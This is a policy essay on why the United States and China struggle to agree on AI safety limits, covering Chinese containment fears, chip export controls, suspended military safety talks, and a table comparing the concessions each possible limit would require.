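Chinese officials worry more that the United States would use an agreement against China than that it would break one. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, describes this concern in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington has used national security to justify its export controls and its blacklists of Chinese companies, and Chinese leaders fear that it will use AI safety the same way.

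The United States and China clashed over technology in the days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On November 15 the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including joint action against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped to draft the latest curbs, sat beside Trump at the meeting with Xi, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

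Some American supporters of the talks confirm another Chinese fear. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value the talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore begins well before anyone proposes inspections. An honest Chinese account of which AI failures worry Beijing would help both countries prevent accidents, but it would also show Washington where Chinese systems are weak.

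Beijing's complaint also serves its own interests, since a country that is behind in chips gains from describing every chip control as a misuse of safety arguments. China uses trade as leverage too. It has restricted exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs, and its suspension of one such ban was due to expire in late November.

China has also withheld safety talks to show displeasure. Its meetings with the United States on naval and air safety stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The two militaries met again in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. An AI incident channel could stop working in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, when it would be most useful.

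The two sets of complaints need different remedies. Better monitoring would help if China might break a promise, but it does nothing if the United States might use safety as an excuse to hold China back, and more access for American inspectors could make that problem worse. Thorbecke wants the safety talks kept apart from bargaining over tariffs and chips. They now take place under the same mechanism as the trade talks, and Bessent and He are in charge of both. This makes it easy for either side to offer safety commitments in exchange for chips, or to suspend the AI dialogue when a trade dispute gets worse.

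Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes a paradox in which the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. Her first condition for escaping this security dilemma is reciprocity, including in reporting safety incidents.

### What the powers have been willing to accept

The following table compares the possible limits by what they would require the United States and China to give up.

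| Limit | Position at the end of November 2026 | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear use | Both affirmed it in 2024 | No change that either has announced |
| Notice of AI incidents | Both agreed to a channel in September | Some information about accidents and systems |
| People take part in major military operations | Washington announced it, Beijing has published nothing as specific | Little, if approving a whole operation is enough |
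| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Undecided until at least 2028 | Possibly weapons that both armies want |
| A cap on training powerful models | Neither government has publicly proposed one | Slower progress for leading companies |

States agree less often as the limits become more demanding. This fits the claim by Downs and his colleagues that governments readily sign treaties that require little of them. It also fits Gray's view that states won't give up the weapons that matter to their quarrel, but that view doesn't explain why rivals bother with the measures in the first two rows. The simplest explanation is that both governments fear an accidental war, or an AI system that neither controls. Their hostility makes a mistake more likely to end in war, which gives them more reason to talk.

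No AI agreement has yet tested whether monitoring can replace trust, because neither government has proposed a limit that would need inspectors. Sacks cited the lack of verification when he argued against a slowdown. Trump's objections are different. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Perfect inspection of Chinese data centers would not address either objection, because a cap would still cost American companies money and a country that expects to win would still want to race. On training limits, then, the United States looks closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma. In 2017, Putin expressed a belief similar to Trump's when he told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

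China's preferences are harder to read. The Chinese foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while Washington has no single office for the subject. In June China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control. But China's current five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology, and its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI fundamentally changes military struggle. Chinese researchers published about 60 percent more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to figures Thorbecke cites from Concordia AI, a research group. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year. Chinese scientists take the risks seriously, but that doesn't show Xi would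 accept a limit, especially one that froze China in second place.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, according to The Straits Times. That confidence also makes him less likely to accept a limit. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

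Preferences can change if leaders come to fear the technology. On November 20 Trump said that superintelligence "may be too super", and gave this as a reason for the joint guardrails. Two days later Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, such fears turn a race into an assurance game once they are strong enough in both governments. Trump's remark is a small sign of this fear in Washington, but at the same press conference he also said that whoever wins the race wins.
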